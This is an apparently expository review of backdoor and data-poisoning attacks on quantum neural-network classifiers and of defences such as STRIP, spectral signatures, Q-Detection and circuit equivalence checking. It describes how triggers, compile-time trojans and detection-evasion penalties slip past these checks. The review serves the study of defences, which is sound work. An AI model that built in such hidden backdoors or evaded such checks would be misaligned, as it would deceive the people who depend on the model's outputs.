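With 1,000 runs (shots) per input, the standard error of each qubit's estimated expectation value is at most 0.032. A batch of 1,000 inputs then requires a million runs, which take 100 seconds at an assumed 10,000 runs per second. Each run measures every qubit, so more qubits don't require more runs, but halving the standard error requires four times as many.

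The errors of the separate qubits add up when the defender calculates distances. If the same input goes through an eight-qubit circuit twice, with 1,000 shots each time, the two sets of averages typically differ by up to

$$\sqrt{2 \times 8/1000} \approx 0.13.$$

With 100 shots, the difference would be up to 0.4. If the triggered inputs formed a cluster closer to the real 7s than that, it would be hard to distinguish. An operator who already measures the outputs for ordinary predictions can reuse them without taking more measurements, if each prediction used enough shots.

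Hardware noise makes the problem worse because it pulls the averages towards zero, and so towards each other. If the distance between two clusters shrank by a factor of nine, as one qubit's typical output did in Ajmal and colleagues' simulation, the defender would need 81 times as many shots to separate them equally well. Measuring 1,000 inputs would then take over two hours instead of 100 seconds.

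Wang and colleagues don't give a number of shots for their simulations, but they acknowledge that the method needs enough measurements to work and that taking them could be slow on real machines. They also note that they tested mainly small circuits with two classes, and that an attacker might design triggers that make the outputs less unusual.

### STRIP blends each input with others

STRIP tests each input separately, so it doesn't need several triggered inputs in one batch. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed it for classical networks. The defender blends the incoming image with many clean images, one at a time, and runs each blend through the model. If the image is a clean 8, blending it with a 3 or a 0 should make the model's predictions vary. If it has a strong trigger, the model may give the target class almost every time, whatever the other image is.

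The method measures this with entropy. Suppose the model gives a blend the probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_M$ for the $M$ classes. The entropy of that prediction is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i,$$

and STRIP averages it over all the blends. With four classes, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% have an entropy of 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.24 bits. A low average is suspicious.

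This formula measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, on average. That doesn't quite match the usual explanation, which is that clean blends get different labels and triggered blends all get the same one. If a model confidently classified one blend as a 3 and the next as a 0, the entropy would be low even though the labels changed. The method works because networks are usually uncertain about blends of two digits.

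The defender needs only clean inputs to set a threshold. Gao and colleagues calculated the entropies of clean images, fitted a normal distribution and set the threshold at the value below which 1% of clean images should fall. They tested STRIP on a network that classifies all ten digits, with a small square as the trigger, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images and 100 blends for each. STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 0.75% at a rate of 3%. It missed none in tests on photographs and traffic signs. It also detected a faint trigger that covered the whole image, although Neural Cleanse tends to miss such triggers because they are large.

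There seems to be no published test of STRIP on a purely quantum classifier, and two things could make it less effective there. The first concerns the range of the entropy. In QSentry's circuit, two measured averages go straight into a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The averages differ by at most 2, so the higher probability can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88,$$

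and the entropy can't fall below 0.53 bits. The threshold for the square trigger was 0.026 bits, so a defender who copied it would never flag anything. A threshold from the quantum model's own clean inputs avoids that mistake, but the difference between clean and triggered inputs may still be small. Some models multiply the averages by a constant before the softmax, which restores the range.

The other difficulty comes from the way amplitude encoding treats blends. If $x$ and $t$ are two images that the encoding has scaled to length 1, the measured output of an equal blend is

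$$f(x+t) = \frac{f(x) + f(t) + 2\,x^{\mathsf T} M t}{2 + 2\,x^{\mathsf T} t},$$

where $M$ is the circuit's fixed matrix from the trigger search. The outputs of both images enter with equal weight, so an ordinary image can partly cancel the effect of the trigger. A deep network can respond so strongly to a small patch that the rest of the image hardly matters, but a formula like this leaves less room for that. The wave in the *HarmQ* experiments has more total strength than the digit itself, so it might survive blending better than a patch.

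Blending also multiplies the number of shots. With 100 blends and 1,000 shots each, one input takes 100,000 runs, or ten seconds at the same speed as before. Gao and colleagues found that ten blends were enough on the traffic signs. Their graphics processor handled those ten together in 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for one ordinary prediction. A quantum computer would normally have to run the blends one after another.

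### STRIP against the colour shift

*Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* contains the only reported test on a model with a quantum part. STRIP failed to detect images with the trigger, the same slight colour change that Neural Cleanse missed. Clean and triggered images had very similar entropies, so no threshold could have separated them well. The paper shows the entropies in a graph but gives no error rates.

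Guo and colleagues explain that blending destroys the trigger. In their experiments, changing a single colour by 5% was often enough for a high attack success rate. If the defender blends such an image equally with an unaltered one of similar brightness, the change falls to about 2.5%, and the second image adds other colours. The model may then stop responding to the shift and be as unsure about the blend as it is about a blend of two clean images.

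This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no control test on the patch backdoors, as with Neural Cleanse. Something else about these hybrid models may make their entropies hard to separate.

Triggers made for a single image, like those in Q-DIBA, are another likely weakness, because blending changes the image as well as weakening the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested neither STRIP nor QSentry on their attack. Gao and colleagues' main claim also excludes triggers that work only on certain classes. In a test with such a trigger, the entropies of clean and triggered images differed, but a defender with only clean examples might not have known where to set the threshold.

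### A quantum autoencoder as a filter

Another check on individual inputs comes from research on adversarial perturbations, small input changes that make a model misclassify even though nobody tampered with its training. In *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders*, Andrews, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) place a quantum autoencoder in front of the classifier. This circuit compresses the encoded image into fewer qubits and then reconstructs it. It learns from clean images to leave the spare qubits in the state 0, so if they end up in another state, the input probably differs from the training images.

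The filter adds two numbers for each input,

$$C = F + \frac{l}{2},$$

where $F$ measures how close the spare qubits are to 0 and $l$ is the gap between the classifier's two highest outputs. It rejects inputs with a low $C$, using a threshold from 2,000 clean validation images.

The simulated ten-qubit classifier had an accuracy of 81% on all ten digits. The filter rejected none of the 8,000 clean test images. When an attack changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, the filter rejected 7,003 of the 8,000 images. With changes of up to 5%, it rejected only two, although that attack cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 47%. Reconstructing those images with the autoencoder brought accuracy back up to 75%. On pictures of clothing, the filter rejected only 2,489 of 8,000 images under the 30% attack.

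Andrews and colleagues did not test backdoors, which may be harder for this filter to detect. Adversarial inputs tended to narrow the gap between the classifier's two highest outputs, which averaged 0.20 on clean digits and 0.05 under the strongest attack. A working trigger can instead produce a clear prediction of the target class, which raises $C$ and makes the filter more likely to accept the input. The autoencoder might still detect a strong wave across the image, but it would probably miss the much fainter triggers in Q-DIBA.

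Shot noise would also be a problem for the filter on real hardware. With 1,000 shots, the gap between two outputs has a standard error of up to about 0.045 if their errors are independent. That is almost as large as the average gap under the strongest attack.

### Backdoors with ordinary outputs

All of these checks assume that a trigger leaves some trace in the outputs. The *HarmQ* results might seem to support this, because Zhang and colleagues found that images with the wave formed a separate cluster. But they compared the full quantum states before measurement, and did not test a detector that sees only measured outputs. If two states are a distance $d$ apart by their measure, no qubit's average can differ by more than $2d$, but the averages may also be exactly the same. Two qubits give an example:

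$$\frac{|00\rangle + |11\rangle}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|00\rangle - |11\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These states are as far apart as possible, with $d = 1$, yet in both of them each qubit has an average of 0.

A defender who has the parameters of a small model can avoid this loss of information by simulating the model and clustering its full states. This would be a natural extension of QSentry, and the *HarmQ* pictures suggest that it could work on the wave. Nobody seems to have tested it as a detector on data where the triggered inputs were unknown.

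A malicious trainer can also try to make the outputs of triggered inputs look ordinary. Wang and colleagues say that their attacks included a penalty on unusual measurement results to avoid detection. They don't report how strong the penalty was or what happened without it, so their results don't show how well QSentry withstands an attacker who prioritizes hiding the backdoor.

Some backdoors respond to a machine's noise or to the choice of hardware rather than to individual inputs, and Jiang and Chen point out that QSentry isn't designed for these. If such a backdoor became active, it could change the outputs of a whole batch together, leaving no clean majority for comparison. An operator has a better chance of noticing this by keeping a few hundred clean inputs with their recorded outputs and rerunning them at intervals on the same machine. The comparison has to allow for ordinary hardware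 drift, and it can reveal the backdoor only if the backdoor is active during the check.

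## Can poisoned examples be found in the training data?

A developer who trains a quantum classifier on somebody else's data can check the data for tampering before anyone uses the model. The usual approach is to search the examples under each label for a few that don't belong with the rest. The standard methods for classical networks, spectral signatures and activation clustering (both from 2018), depend on the network's internal features, and it isn't obvious what should replace these in a quantum model.

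### How spectral signatures work

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) first train a network on the suspect data. For each example $x_i$, they record the features $R(x_i)$, a list of numbers from one of the network's last layers. Training should make these features respond strongly to a trigger, because the trigger is a strong clue to the label.

The defender then handles one label at a time. After subtracting the mean features $\bar R$ from those of each example, the defender finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most and gives each example the score

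$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The last step is to remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest. Here are five examples with the same label and two features each:

| Example | Features | After subtracting the mean (2, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
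| Clean | (0, 3) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Poisoned | (6, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squares of the first coordinates add up to 22 and those of the second coordinates to 2, so the examples vary most along the first coordinate. Each example's score is therefore the square of its first coordinate, and the poisoned example clearly stands out by this score.

The poisoned example would not stand out if the clean examples varied more. Suppose the first two examples were (1, −1) and (1, 7), perhaps because people slant this digit in different ways. The mean stays the same, but the squared deviations in the second coordinate now add up to 32, so $v$ points along that coordinate. The two clean examples each score 16 and the poisoned one scores 0, although its features haven't changed.

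Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the means of the two groups are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of each group in any direction. This distance is about $11\sigma$ at a poisoning rate of 5% and $24\sigma$ at 1%. The method can also work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

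In their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. They removed 1.5 times as many images as they had added, so at least a third of the removed images were clean. With 250 cats labelled as horses, the attack success rate was 99.8% and the method removed every poisoned image. With 250 airplanes labelled as birds, the success rate was 74.2% and 57 poisoned images remained, but the success rate after retraining was still only 2%. The method generally missed more images when the backdoor was weaker. It failed on raw pixels because the trigger's signal was too weak without a network to amplify it.

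Other attacks are harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the spectral signature method in which the defender already knew which class was poisoned and flagged 135 of its images. The class contained 100 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the method flagged none of them. A random selection of 135 images would have included about 15 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical than many clean ones. The method is still used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for instance, applies it to models of computer code.

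### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also separate the training examples by label. They reduce each example's features from the last hidden layer to a few numbers, then use k-means to split each class into two clusters. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

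K-means splits a clean class too, so the defender still has to decide whether a split indicates poisoning. Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, which makes a small cluster suspicious. A high silhouette coefficient is another sign, and Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. That threshold would be far too low for a quantum classifier with one or two measured outputs, because even points spread uniformly can score 0.63.

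Their most convincing check takes more computation because the defender has to train a new model without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify the images in that cluster. If 60 images labelled "6" form a cluster, and the new model classifies 50 of them as 3s and only eight as 6s, the images are probably 3s with a trigger. Retraining takes a lot of computation for a large network but little for a simulated eight-qubit circuit.

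Clustering fails if the features of clean and poisoned examples overlap. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10.

### What replaces internal features in a quantum model?

The closest counterpart to a hidden layer seems to be the quantum state just before measurement. A defender can simulate this state for a small circuit, but for most circuits in this literature it contains nothing that training has added. The trainable circuit applies the same reversible operation $U$ to every encoded input, and such an operation preserves all inner products:

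$$\langle U\psi_i | U\psi_j\rangle = \langle\psi_i|U^\dagger U|\psi_j\rangle = \langle\psi_i|\psi_j\rangle.$$

Spectral signatures can be calculated from these inner products alone. Every example therefore gets the same score before and after training, and with amplitude encoding that score is simply the one for the rescaled pixels. The amplification that made the method work on CIFAR-10 cannot happen here. (Circuits that encode the input again between trainable layers are an exception, because their final states do depend on training in a more complicated way.)

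On quantum hardware, the defender would have to reconstruct each state from measurements, which is called state tomography. A general state of $n$ qubits, including noise, is described by $4^n-1$ numbers, or 65,535 for eight qubits. The standard procedure measures each qubit along one of three axes and repeats this for every combination of axes, which takes $3^8 = 6{,}561$ settings for eight qubits. At 1,000 runs per setting and 10,000 runs per second, one image would take 11 minutes and 1,000 images would take more than a week. Twenty qubits would require 3.5 billion settings.

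More economical methods exist for states with little noise, but a defender who has the training set can often avoid reconstruction altogether. With amplitude encoding, the inner product of two states is the cosine similarity of the two images. If angle encoding uses each value $x_k$ once, as a single rotation, the squared inner product of the states for inputs $x$ and $y$ is

$$|\langle\psi(x)|\psi(y)\rangle|^2 = \prod_k \cos^2\!\left(\frac{x_k-y_k}{2}\right).$$

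An ordinary computer can calculate this even for hundreds of qubits. Reconstruction would add information only about the effects of noise, compilation or repeated encoding.

That leaves the measured outputs, which Wang and colleagues use in QSentry as a substitute for hidden-layer activations. These depend on training, because the circuit's angles determine which properties of the state the measurement reveals. But there are few of them, and training pushes the outputs for a triggered 3 towards those for real 6s. A classical hidden layer can have hundreds of features, some of which may still show that the image is a 3. With eight outputs, each an average between −1 and 1, two groups can be at most 5.7 apart. Even at that distance, the guarantee for spectral signatures at a 1% poisoning rate would require a standard deviation below 0.23 within each group.

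### The same trigger looks ordinary in one paper and suspicious in another

Zhang and colleagues report spectral-signature scores in both of their July 2026 papers. The table shows the scores on MNIST for the attacks that appear in both papers, along with each paper's own attack:

| Examples | *HarmQ* | Q-DIBA paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| BadNets (small patch) | 0.115 | 0.205 |
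| Watermark | 0.114 | 0.168 |
| QFGSM | 0.173 | 0.288 |
| The paper's own attack | 0.098 | 0.101 |

*HarmQ* attributes the ordinary score for BadNets to the circuit's failure to learn the patch. The other paper by Zhang and colleagues attributes its high score for BadNets to a repeated pattern that a defender could detect. Yet both papers report the same attack success rate for BadNets (2.77%) and the same clean accuracy (92.63%), so it is hard to see why a trigger that the model has not learned should leave a trace in one case but not in the other.

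A difference in scale doesn't explain why the two papers' scores differ, because the scores don't rise by the same proportion. From the first paper to the second, the clean score rises by 9%, the watermark score by 47% and the BadNets score by 78%. The papers may have used different example images, patches or poisoning rates, or taken the features from different parts of the model. Neither paper specifies which features it used. An image of a 3 labelled "0" can also stand out because its label is wrong, even if the model hasn't learned the patch.

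In *HarmQ*, the stealthiest attack is the one with the lowest score, while in the Q-DIBA paper it is the one with the score closest to the clean score. By the Q-DIBA paper's standard, BadNets and the watermark would be stealthier than HarmQ in the comparison reported in *HarmQ*.

### Why these scores don't give a detection rate

*HarmQ* describes its scores as coming from "an MNIST sample", and the Q-DIBA paper compares its scores with that of a clean reference sample. Calculating a detection rate requires the scores of all the examples in a class, because clean examples' scores also vary. If the projections of clean images follow a normal distribution and their average score is 0.122, about one clean image in five would score above 0.205, the figure for BadNets, and one in eight above 0.288. At that rate, a threshold of 0.205 would flag about 185 clean images in a class with 950 clean and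 50 poisoned ones.

If the published scores are averages over many images, the differences between them are more reliable, but they still don't show how much the score distributions overlap. A useful test would be to remove a fixed number of examples from a dataset with a stated poisoning rate and count how many of the removed examples were poisoned, as Tran and colleagues did.

The poisoning rate matters because poisoned examples also move the class mean. If the clean and poisoned examples form two tight groups, the poisoned ones score $((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^2$ times as high as the clean ones, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. This ratio is 361 at 5%, 5.4 at 30% and 1 at 50%. In the Q-DIBA training procedure, about 31% of the images labelled "0" carry their own trigger, so a modest score is less surprising than it would be at 5%.

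Triggers that vary from input to input weaken methods that look for a shared pattern. In the Q-DIBA scenario, though, the customer never receives the altered training set, so they could not screen it.

### A separate cluster with a low score

HarmQ has the lowest score in its own comparison, but a plot in the same paper shows images with its wave trigger as a separate cluster of quantum states. Zhang and colleagues take the cluster as evidence that the circuit has learned a distinct representation of the trigger. The cluster can't be evidence of this for the circuits they describe, which encode the image only once. The plot's distances depend only on inner products between the states, which training doesn't change in such circuits, so an untrained circuit would give exactly the same distances.

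The cluster comes from the wave itself, which is stronger than the digit. If the two patterns overlap little, the wave accounts for about 56% of the squared length of the encoded image. A defender could therefore look for the cluster in the training images before training any model, without using a quantum computer.

The low score and the cluster can be consistent, because spectral signatures use only the direction of greatest variation and the cluster may lie in another, as in the example with the slanted digits. A defender could check several directions or cluster the encoded images. Another possible explanation is that the scores came from measured outputs, where a working trigger makes an image resemble the target class.

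### Q-Detection uses quantum computing to protect an ordinary network

*Q-Detection* (He, Lin and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) relies on the idea that a model trained mostly on clean data should make larger errors on poisoned examples. It measures the model's loss $L_i$ on each example, and a small weighting network converts that loss into a weight $S(L_i)$ between 0 and 1. A high weight means the example is probably clean.

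Training alternates between two goals. The model changes its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the weighted loss, while the weighting network changes its parameters $\psi$ to leave as much loss as possible outside the selected data:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i S(L_i)\,L_i, \qquad \max_\psi \sum_i \big(1-S(L_i)\big)\,L_i.$$

The method first tries each update on a copy of the model, so that a poor set of weights doesn't damage the original. Giving every example a weight of 0 would trivially satisfy the second goal as written. Something else in the procedure must prevent this, but the paper doesn't explain what.

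The quantum part is the training of the weighting network. He and colleagues write it as a quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation problem (QUBO), which means choosing variables $x_i$ that are 0 or 1 to minimise

$$x^{\mathsf T}Qx + \sum_i h_i x_i.$$

For instance, $3x_1x_2 - x_1 - x_2$ is lowest when exactly one of the two variables is 1. Quantum annealers are built to search for such minima. In Q-Detection, the variables represent neurons in the weighting network, not decisions to keep or discard particular images. The annealer finds one low-energy setting of the variables without a penalty and another with a penalty that pulls the output neurons towards their targets. The program uses the differences between the two settings to adjust the network's connections.

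The network converts each example's loss into a weight. If the weight always falls as the loss rises, choosing the examples with the highest weights is the same as choosing those with the lowest losses. The network can then help only through its effect on the model during training.

The method protects ResNet-18, an ordinary image network with no quantum circuit. He et al. trained the network on GTSRB, which has 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They mostly simulated the quantum hardware. The attacks were targeted label flipping, BadNets, and Narcissus, which plants a trigger without changing any labels.

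### How good are the results?

The task was to pick 4,000 clean images. The score was the share of poisoned images among those picked, as a percentage of the share in a random selection, so 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than chance.

| Method | Label flipping | Narcissus | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class mean | 15% to 88% | 0% | 0% to 57% |
| Loss early in training | 0% to 7% | 94% to 236% | 0% to 121% |
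| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 77% to 118% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-Sift | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Q-Detection, simulated annealer, 500 qubits | 0% | 0% to 267% | 0% to 366% |
| Q-Detection, simulated annealer, 5,000 qubits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 5,000 simulated qubits, Q-Detection made a perfect selection in all 16 settings, as did Meta-Sift, the purely classical method it closely builds on. With 500 qubits, Q-Detection did much worse than chance at the higher backdoor poisoning rates. The autoencoder could not find flipped labels because it uses only the images, which label flipping doesn't change.

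The 366% figure is impossible if 30% of the whole training set is poisoned, because a selection made up entirely of poisoned images would score only 333%. The poisoning rate may instead be a share of one class, in which case a random selection of 4,000 images would contain roughly 28 poisoned ones, not 1,200.

Picking 4,000 clean images is also easier than finding all the poisoned ones. If 10% of the training set is poisoned, about 35,300 images are clean, and the selection leaves out 89% of them. Someone with only a few thousand examples might not be able to leave out such a large share.

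The claimed speed advantage of more than 20% is an estimate. He and colleagues measured 69 minutes with simulated quantum computing, of which 66.9 were spent on the simulation. They assumed that real hardware would be 1,000 times as fast, which would bring the total down to 2.17 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for Meta-Sift. The procedure calls the quantum machine 3,568 times, so an extra delay of 14 milliseconds per call would cancel the advantage. Calls over the internet usually take longer than that.

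### Q-Detection on quantum classifiers

The weighting network needs only losses, so the method can also screen data for a quantum model. Nowmi and colleagues tried this on nine-qubit classifiers after poisoning the labels with QUID. They used simulated annealing in place of a quantum machine and did not simulate noise. The table gives accuracy on the ten digits before and after filtering, as a share of the clean model's accuracy.

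| Encoding and layers | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, 2 | 69% → 65% | 23% → 35% | 22% → 21% |
| Angle, 10 | 80% → 75% | 20% → 47% | 19% → 19% |
| Amplitude, 2 | 56% → 70% | 29% → 33% | 26% → 28% |
| Amplitude, 10 | 63% → 75% | 21% → 39% | 19% → 19% |
| Amplitude, 50 | 74% → 71% | 23% → 28% | 18% → 20% |

The ten-layer circuit with angle encoding gained most, at 30%. Its clean accuracy was only 55.8%, so the filter raised its actual accuracy from about 11% to 26%, which is still poor. At 10%, the filter slightly reduced accuracy for both angle-encoded circuits. At 50%, it hardly helped. With simulated noise, the ten-layer circuit's relative accuracy at 30% fell from 20% to 16%, although other circuits still gained.

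Nowmi and colleagues explain that Q-Detection needs the losses to vary gradually, and that the losses of poisoned examples in amplitude-encoded models are too similar. QUID also assigns wrong labels consistently, so a model can learn them and have a low loss on the examples Q-Detection should reject. Nowmi and colleagues report accuracy and attack success, but not how many wrong labels Q-Detection found. Wang and colleagues found that Q-Detection came close behind QSentry, but they tested it on triggered inputs, so their comparison gives little evidence of how well it finds wrong labels.

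### Checking labels against encoded states

QUID looks for the class whose encoded states are least like the example's own, and a defender can use the same comparison to look for wrong labels. Nowmi and colleagues' version of the attack represents each class $c$ by the average $P_c$ of the matrices $|\psi_j\rangle\langle\psi_j|$ of its members. The squared distance from an example to the class is

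$$\big\|\,|\psi_i\rangle\langle\psi_i| - P_c\,\big\|^2 = 1 + \mathrm{tr}(P_c^2) - 2\,\langle\psi_i|P_c|\psi_i\rangle.$$

The last term contains the average squared inner product between the example and the members of the class, which measures how similar they are. The middle term depends only on how much the members resemble each other, and it can mislead a defender. Suppose an example has an average similarity of 0.5 to class A and 0.3 to class B, while $\mathrm{tr}(P_c^2)$ is 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. The squared distances are 0.7 and 0.6, so B counts as nearer although the example is more like A. Comparing the similarities directly is safer.

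Handwritten 1s look much alike, so their average probably has a large middle term, and QUID may have relabelled most of its chosen examples as 1s. The defender should therefore calculate the class averages from a few trusted examples, not from the suspect data.

There seems to be no published test of such a check, and false alarms would be a problem. A rule that assigns each digit to the nearest class average is right only about 80% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 labels were wrong, it would flag about 2,000 correct ones. Flagging a label only when it names the class least similar to the example, out of the ten, should cause far fewer false alarms, and QUID picks almost exactly those labels. An attacker who expects this check can choose a more similar class, though each wrong label would then do less harm. Comparing an example with the examples most similar to it would be more precise than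 using class averages, and with the formulas above it doesn't require quantum hardware.

A label check can also expose some backdoors. Triggers as faint as those in Q-DIBA hardly change the encoded state, so a 3 with such a trigger still looks like a 3 but has the label "0". Making the trigger fainter therefore doesn't help the attacker avoid this check. A strong wave trigger moves the image away from the other 3s, but the poisoned images may then form their own cluster.

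Comparing images with their labels cannot reveal attacks that leave the labels correct. Nowmi and colleagues tested one that adds a trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it succeeded on 96% to 98% of triggered digits in amplitude-encoded circuits. Each poisoned 6 is correctly labeled as a 6, so a defender would have to notice the pattern that the poisoned images share.

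## Can the tampering be found in the circuit itself?

A model can contain a backdoor even if its developer has checked every training example. Debus and colleagues point out that an attacker can add gates to a circuit design before the developer trains it, or alter the compiled circuit just before deployment. A backdoor can even appear when an untampered compiler simplifies a circuit. To find these backdoors, the defender has to examine the circuit, and the original and compiled versions can give different results.

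### Gates that a configuration file switches on

*QTrojan* describes an attack on people who download a circuit design and train it on their own data. The attacker adds a few one-qubit gates, which normally do nothing, around the encoding step. Before each compilation, the user downloads a configuration file with the quantum computer's latest calibration. A few extra lines in that file switch the gates on. The gates then override the input image, so the rest of the circuit always receives the same state and the model always predicts the target class.

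Clean training data don't help, because the added gates are outside the part of the circuit that training adjusts. *QDoor* calls retraining on private data the "ultimate solution" for removing backdoors, but a QTrojan victim has already trained the circuit on private data.

*QTrojan* and *QDoor* report very different clean accuracies for the QTrojan attack, but both can be right because they define "clean" differently. In *QTrojan*, it means that the configuration file is harmless, so the attack's gates are off. The paper reports a clean accuracy of 98.25% on two digits, the same as without the attack and better than the 91.56% for a backdoor from poisoned data. *QDoor*, by largely the same researchers, reports 0% clean accuracy and 100% attack success for QTrojan on two digits, but there "clean" means that the image has no trigger, and the gates are on.

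The 0% still can't come from an ordinary test. A model that gives every image the same answer is right half the time on two balanced classes and a quarter of the time on four, but *QDoor* reports 0% for both. The paper probably counted only images from outside the target class.

An ordinary accuracy test would expose the backdoor only while the gates are on. Twenty images, ten from each class, would then be enough, because all of them would get the same label. Jiang and Chen list QTrojan as "always-ON" in a table but say its activation depends on the configuration, which fits the original paper better. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration file used in the test, and the user should rerun a small labelled set whenever the file changes.

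The user can also look for the gates directly. There may be only one to find, since in a test on two digits, adding a single gate to one of 16 qubits was enough for 100% attack success. But if a gate near the encoding step has an angle that comes from neither the input nor the training, there should be an explanation for it.

### A backdoor that appears during compilation

QDoor exploits approximate compilation, which looks for a circuit with fewer two-qubit gates that stays within a set tolerance of the original. It needs no extra gates and no dishonest compiler. The attacker trains the original circuit to classify images correctly with or without the trigger, while making its likely compiled versions assign triggered images to the target class. The attacker therefore has to anticipate how the user will compile the circuit.

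The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate at a tolerance of 0.01, on the two IBM machines in the study.

| Task | Before compilation | Melbourne | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 96.4% / 0% | 96.1% / 100% | 94.7% / 92.6% |
| Two kinds of clothing | 82.5% / 0% | 84.2% / 99.8% | 82.1% / 93% |
| Four digits | 64.4% / 0% | 57.4% / 68.6% | 51.3% / 62.7% |
| Four kinds of clothing | 63.8% / 0% | 58.2% / 78.6% | 47.9% / 81.1% |

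For two digits on Melbourne, compilation changed clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raised the attack success rate from 0% to 100%. A trigger search on the original circuit would find nothing, because that circuit doesn't have the backdoor yet. Defenders therefore have to test the compiled circuit. *QDoor* proposes this but does not try it.

The zeros before compilation are surprising. The original circuit for four digits misclassifies over a third of images, so ordinary mistakes alone should put about 12% of the other digits in the target class. If the zeros are right, the trigger prevents the original circuit from predicting the target class, and a defender might be able to detect this.

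A more direct test would be to run both versions on the same inputs and search for a pattern that makes them disagree. Approximation errors should cause some disagreement on images near a boundary between classes, but a single pattern that makes the compiled version, but not the original, assign most images to one class would be strong evidence of this attack. No published work seems to have tested this idea.

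Whether the backdoor activates also depends on the compilation tolerance. On Melbourne, tolerances between 0.001 and 0.1 activated it with little loss of attack success, while on the noisier Cambridge machine only 0.01 and 0.1 did. Even at a fixed tolerance, the compiler can find several circuits with the same number of two-qubit gates, so it is safest to save the compiled circuit that passed the tests and run it instead of recompiling.

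Exact compilation should leave this kind of backdoor inactive, and better hardware has reduced the extra errors it introduces. Approximate compilation cut one of the clothing circuits in *QDoor* from 32 two-qubit gates to 16. At the paper's error rate of 1.8% per gate, this lowers the share of runs with an error from 44% to 25%. At 0.1%, which the best current machines reach, the share falls only from about 3% to 2%. A circuit this small therefore gains little accuracy from approximate compilation on such a machine, though larger circuits may still need it.

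### Extra gates that cancel out

*Quantum Properties Trojans (QuPTs) for Attacking Quantum Neural Networks* (Bhowmik, Humble and Thapliyal, 2025) describes three ways to add gates that reduce accuracy on all inputs instead of responding to a trigger in the image. The first applies a series of operations and then their inverses, which cancel out in an exact simulation, but on a real machine every gate adds noise. The second adds a control qubit so that a tampered configuration file can switch the noise on. The third uses the same kind of switch for Hadamard gates, which scramble the encoded image even without noise.

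They tested the designs on a classifier for the digits 0 and 1, with 200 validation images:

| Added gates | Exact simulation | Simulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 65% |
| Cancelling pairs, with or without the switch | 70% | 57% |
| Hadamard gates | 50% | 50% |

The 23% loss of accuracy in the abstract is relative. Accuracy fell 15 points, from 65% to 50%, and the attacked model labelled every image "0". The model was weak even before the attack, since other quantum classifiers score well above 90% on these two digits.

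A test in an exact simulator isn't enough to catch the cancelling pairs. A test on the machine would show the loss, but a user might blame the eight-point drop on ordinary noise. Counting gates would be more informative, because the experiment repeated a block of gates 50 times. A compiler that simplifies circuits might also remove many of the pairs.

### How equivalence checking works

Equivalence checking compares what two circuits do, not how they look. Each circuit corresponds to a matrix that turns any input state into an output state. Peham, Burgholzer and Wille (2022), in *Equivalence Checking of Parameterized Quantum Circuits*, define two circuits with matrices $U$ and $V$ as equivalent if

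$$U^\dagger V = e^{i\gamma} I.$$

Here $U^\dagger$ reverses the first circuit, $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, and $e^{i\gamma}$ is an overall phase that no measurement can detect. Running one circuit and then the other in reverse must return every input to its original state.

Users often compile a trainable circuit once, with its angles left as variables, and fill in the values later. The original and compiled circuits must therefore agree for all possible angles. Testing a single setting can miss an error, because a compiler error that mixes up two angles has no effect when they are equal. Peham and colleagues first try to prove equality by rewriting both circuits symbolically. If that fails, they test specific angles, with random ones as a last resort. They prove that the chance of random angles hiding a real difference is zero.

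Such a check would expose an added gate that changes the circuit's function, but not QuPTs' cancelling pairs, because the circuits with and without them are exactly equivalent. It would also miss QTrojan's gates if the defender compared the circuits while those gates were switched off.

After approximate compilation, exact equality is the wrong test, because practically every honestly compiled circuit would fail it. *Quantum Design Automation* (2025), a survey, calls the requirement "overly restrictive" in this setting. A defender needs a measure of how far apart the circuits are. *Approximate Equivalence Checking of Noisy Quantum Circuits* (2021) uses the Jamiolkowski fidelity, which for two noise-free circuits with $n$ qubits is

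$$F = \frac{|\mathrm{Tr}(U^\dagger V)|^2}{4^n}.$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The fidelity is 1 for equivalent circuits and lower for others.

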